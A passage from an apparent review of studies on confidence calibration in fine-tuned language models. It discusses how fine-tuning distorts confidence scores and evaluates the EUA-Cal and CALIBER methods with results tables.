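| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.12 | −0.34 | +0.27 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +0.33 | −0.25 | +0.16 |

This score improved everywhere except on SQuAD, where it got worse for three of the four models. Some improvements may mean little, because a model that has not yet learned a task may just continue the text, in which case its confidence has little to do with answer quality. Flores and colleagues therefore also compared the model after one pass through the training data with the final model. Correlation improved in 85 of the 144 combinations, but none of those changes was significant.

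The amount of training also mattered, and a correlation could fall by as much as 0.39 from one pass to the next. For Flan-T5 on SQuAD, the ratio between the probabilities of the top output and a lower-ranked one worked well for five passes, but then the entropy from dropout runs overtook it. A developer who picks the score that works best early in training may therefore end up with one that works poorly later.

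Fine-tuning tends to raise token probabilities whether or not the output improves. On SQuAD, 51% of Llama's answers became more probable but worse between the first pass and the end of training, while 12% became less probable but better. By contrast, the scores based on variation between dropout runs more often became too low.

The researchers looked at pairs of outputs that confidence had ranked correctly before a training pass and incorrectly after it. When they measured confidence by average token log probability, 68.5% of these reversals happened because the model became more confident in the worse output, while the better output remained better. In the rest, the quality of the outputs changed and the confidence ranking did not change to match.

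The other cause is that a model gives higher probability to text resembling its training data, even when the answer is wrong. On SQuAD and GSM8K, confidence rose with an example's similarity to the closest training example. The correlations were small, so similarity can explain only a little of the change, but a single temperature can't correct this effect because it varies between examples.

As a practical test, Flores and colleagues fine-tuned the models on part of TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and used the scores to detect right answers in the rest. The AUROC fell in 23 of 48 cases, about what one would expect if fine-tuning moved the values at random. Many values were close to 0.5 before and after fine-tuning. These results are a reason to distrust the scores on such questions, but weak evidence that fine-tuning made them worse. The study doesn't propose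 a correction, and none of its tests used corrupted inputs or tried a fine-tuned model on a different task.

### Keeping the doubts of an earlier model

The late decline in calibration that Guo and colleagues found in image classifiers also occurs in fine-tuned language models. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that further fine-tuning raised Llama3-8B's accuracy on SciQ, a set of four-choice science questions, from 93.0% to 93.4%, but also raised its ECE from 2.8% to 6.3%. The paper's method, early uncertainty anchored calibration (EUA-Cal), uses an early version of the model to limit how confident the final one becomes.

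1. Freeze an early version of the model as the anchor. For language models, this is either the pre-trained model or one that has had only 5 to 15 fine-tuning steps, chosen on held-out questions.
2. Record the probabilities a that the anchor gives to the options of each training question, and the vector that represents the question inside the anchor.
3. For each option letter, average the vectors of the questions whose correct answer has that letter. Questions count for more if the anchor gave the correct answer a high probability. The average is the letter's prototype.
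4. Compare each question's vector with all the prototypes by cosine similarity, and turn the similarities into probabilities q with a softmax. A question that lies between two prototypes gets a divided distribution.
5. Fine-tune the model on the correct answers while penalizing it for moving away from a and q.

If p is the model's current distribution, the loss for one question is

L = −ln p(correct) + α·KL(a ‖ p) + β·KL(q ‖ p)

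KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The weights α and β are between 0.1 and 0.3.

The effect is easier to see after combining the three terms. For a single question, the loss is lowest when

p = (y + α·a + β·q) / (1 + α + β)

where y is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Suppose both weights are 0.2. If the anchor gave the correct option 0.98 and the prototypes gave it 0.90, the best value for p is 0.98. If they gave it 0.60 and 0.50, the best value is 0.87. Label smoothing would set the same target for both questions, whereas EUA-Cal asks for less confidence on the one that the early model found hard. With weights of at most 0.3, the target for the correct option is always at least 0.62, so the loss never favours a wrong answer on a training question.

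Xie and colleagues' method barely reduced accuracy on the original task. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and tested it on other questions from the same set. Accuracy was 92.72%, compared with 92.81% after ordinary fine-tuning, and the expected calibration error (ECE) was 1.67%, compared with 6.54%.

They then tested the same models on three new datasets. ARC-Challenge contains harder science questions from the same source as ARC-Easy, and CommonsenseQA asks about everyday situations. The strongest alternatives were evidential deep learning (EDL), which trains a model to output an amount of evidence for each option, and IB-EDL, a version that suppresses excessive evidence. Each cell gives accuracy and then ECE, in percent:

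| Fine-tuning on ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | SciQ | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.81 / 18.25 | 92.43 / 6.72 | 72.07 / 25.42 |
| EDL | 79.66 / 13.27 | 92.73 / 2.32 | 72.54 / 18.40 |
| IB-EDL | 79.80 / 11.14 | 92.43 / 3.17 | 72.18 / 16.05 |
| EUA-Cal | 77.59 / 9.25 | 92.17 / 2.50 | 73.11 / 12.48 |

EUA-Cal halved the ECE on ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but it lost 2.2 points of accuracy on ARC-Challenge, far more than on the dataset it trained on. A developer who checked only ARC-Easy would have missed this larger loss. The model remained overconfident. If its confidence on CommonsenseQA was too high throughout, that confidence averaged about 86%, while 73% of its answers were right.

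The comparison leaves out two simple alternatives: temperature scaling, and stopping training early to keep the anchor, the early version of the model. On SciQ, the early version of Llama3-8B had an accuracy of 93.0% and an ECE of 2.8%, compared with 93.9% and 2.2% for EUA-Cal trained on that dataset. Stopping early would therefore have given most of the improvement in calibration, with accuracy about one point lower. The researchers also don't report how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

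Xie and colleagues corrupted only images in their tests, and EUA-Cal had a lower ECE than most other methods under noise, blur and similar damage. They tested question answering only on new datasets. Their result may not extend to damaged questions, since Feng and colleagues found that early versions of the DrQA reader were no less confident on nonsense than the final one.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

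Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, so their confidence can change along the way. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to state its confidence twice. The model first estimates how likely it is to solve the problem, before it starts reasoning, and then estimates how likely its particular answer is to be right, after it has given one.

They use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at each problem and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. An attempt in the required format earns

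R = 1 + c + [1 − (p_pre − s)²] + [1 − (p_post − c)²]

The 1 is the reward for following the format. The variable c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and s is the share of all attempts at that problem that were right. If 20 of 32 attempts succeed, s is 0.625, which is the target for the first confidence in every attempt. The last term gives a wrong answer 0.91 for a final confidence of 0.3, but only 0.19 for a final confidence of 0.9. The reward for right answers prevents the model from maximizing the other terms by giving wrong answers with zero confidence.

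This reward counts every attempt, so its average is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of success. NOVA's filter, by contrast, kept only the best-scoring response to each question.

The first confidence has the same target in every attempt at a problem, so its reward varies little and gives a weak training signal. When the researchers trained everything together from the start, the first confidence collapsed to a handful of values, so they trained it alone for the first 400 of 500 steps in a 7-billion-parameter model and for the first 100 steps in a 30-billion-parameter one.

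The researchers trained both models on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. On 1,000 further problems of this kind, accuracy was 0.9 points lower for the smaller model and 1.6 points lower for the larger than with training that rewarded only right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.211 to 0.028 for the smaller model and from 0.162 to 0.022 for the larger. The ECEs may be slightly too low, because the researchers chose which version of each model to keep by its calibration on these same 1,000 problems.

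The models rewarded only for right answers must have stated a confidence near 100% on almost every mathematics problem, because their accuracy and ECE add up to almost exactly 1 and their AUROCs were 0.502 and 0.528. The training made their calibration on new questions worse. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the smaller model's ECE rose from 0.419 to 0.609.

Finlay and colleagues tested three new datasets, none with corrupted inputs. These were GPQA; TriviaQA, which the models answered from memory; and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. In each cell of the next table, the first value is for training on correctness alone, the second is for the single-confidence method with the lowest ECE on that dataset, and the third is for CALIBER, using the confidence stated after the answer.

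| Model and dataset | Accuracy, % | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GPQA | 38.6 / 37.3 / 38.2 | 0.609 / 0.127 / 0.093 | 0.503 / 0.599 / 0.585 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 64.5 / 65.2 / 63.0 | 0.317 / 0.121 / 0.082 | 0.674 / 0.840 / 0.809 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 4.9 / 5.3 / 5.0 | 0.789 / 0.464 / 0.296 | 0.627 / 0.657 / 0.669 |
| 30B, GPQA | 59.9 / 58.8 / 58.0 | 0.400 / 0.090 / 0.025 | 0.503 / 0.733 / 0.731 |
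| 30B, TriviaQA | 57.4 / 54.9 / 57.0 | 0.418 / 0.119 / 0.111 | 0.509 / 0.839 / 0.857 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 5.1 / 4.8 / 4.9 | 0.942 / 0.374 / 0.399 | 0.506 / 0.599 / 0.673 |

CALIBER had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) in five of the six rows, but it didn't always rank answers better. On GPQA, the smaller model's confidence averaged 0.47 for right answers and 0.41 for wrong ones. Both averages are close to its accuracy of 38%, but they are too close to each other to help much in deciding which answers to trust.

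The models were far too confident on SimpleQA. They answered only about 5% of the questions correctly, but CALIBER's final confidence averaged about 35% in the smaller model and 45% in the larger one. Always stating 5% would have given a much better ECE and Brier score. Finlay and colleagues treat SimpleQA separately because it leaves few correct answers for estimating calibration and AUROC. But 5% of its 4,326 questions is still about 216, more than the 198 questions in their whole GPQA test, so overconfidence is a bigger problem here than the small number of correct answers.

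To test whether each confidence needs its own target, the researchers swapped the two targets. This raised the ECE on all three new datasets for both models, for example from 0.111 to 0.256 on TriviaQA for the larger one. But the swap also changed the target of the final confidence, which is the one they evaluated. The researchers also compared CALIBER with a method that states only a final confidence, with the same target, which is a better test of the first confidence. That method had a higher ECE than CALIBER in all six comparisons, so adding the first confidence, or the altered training schedule that came with it, helped.

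In Finlay and colleagues' results, the larger model's first confidence averaged 0.93 on the mathematics problems, 0.89 on GPQA and 0.88 on SimpleQA, while its accuracies were 82%, 58% and 5%. Within each dataset, its first confidence was almost the same for questions it went on to get right and those it got wrong. Nearly all the useful information in this model's confidence appeared only after it had reasoned and answered. These results are hard to reconcile with the researchers' suggestion that the first confidence helps because it captures how solvable a question is.
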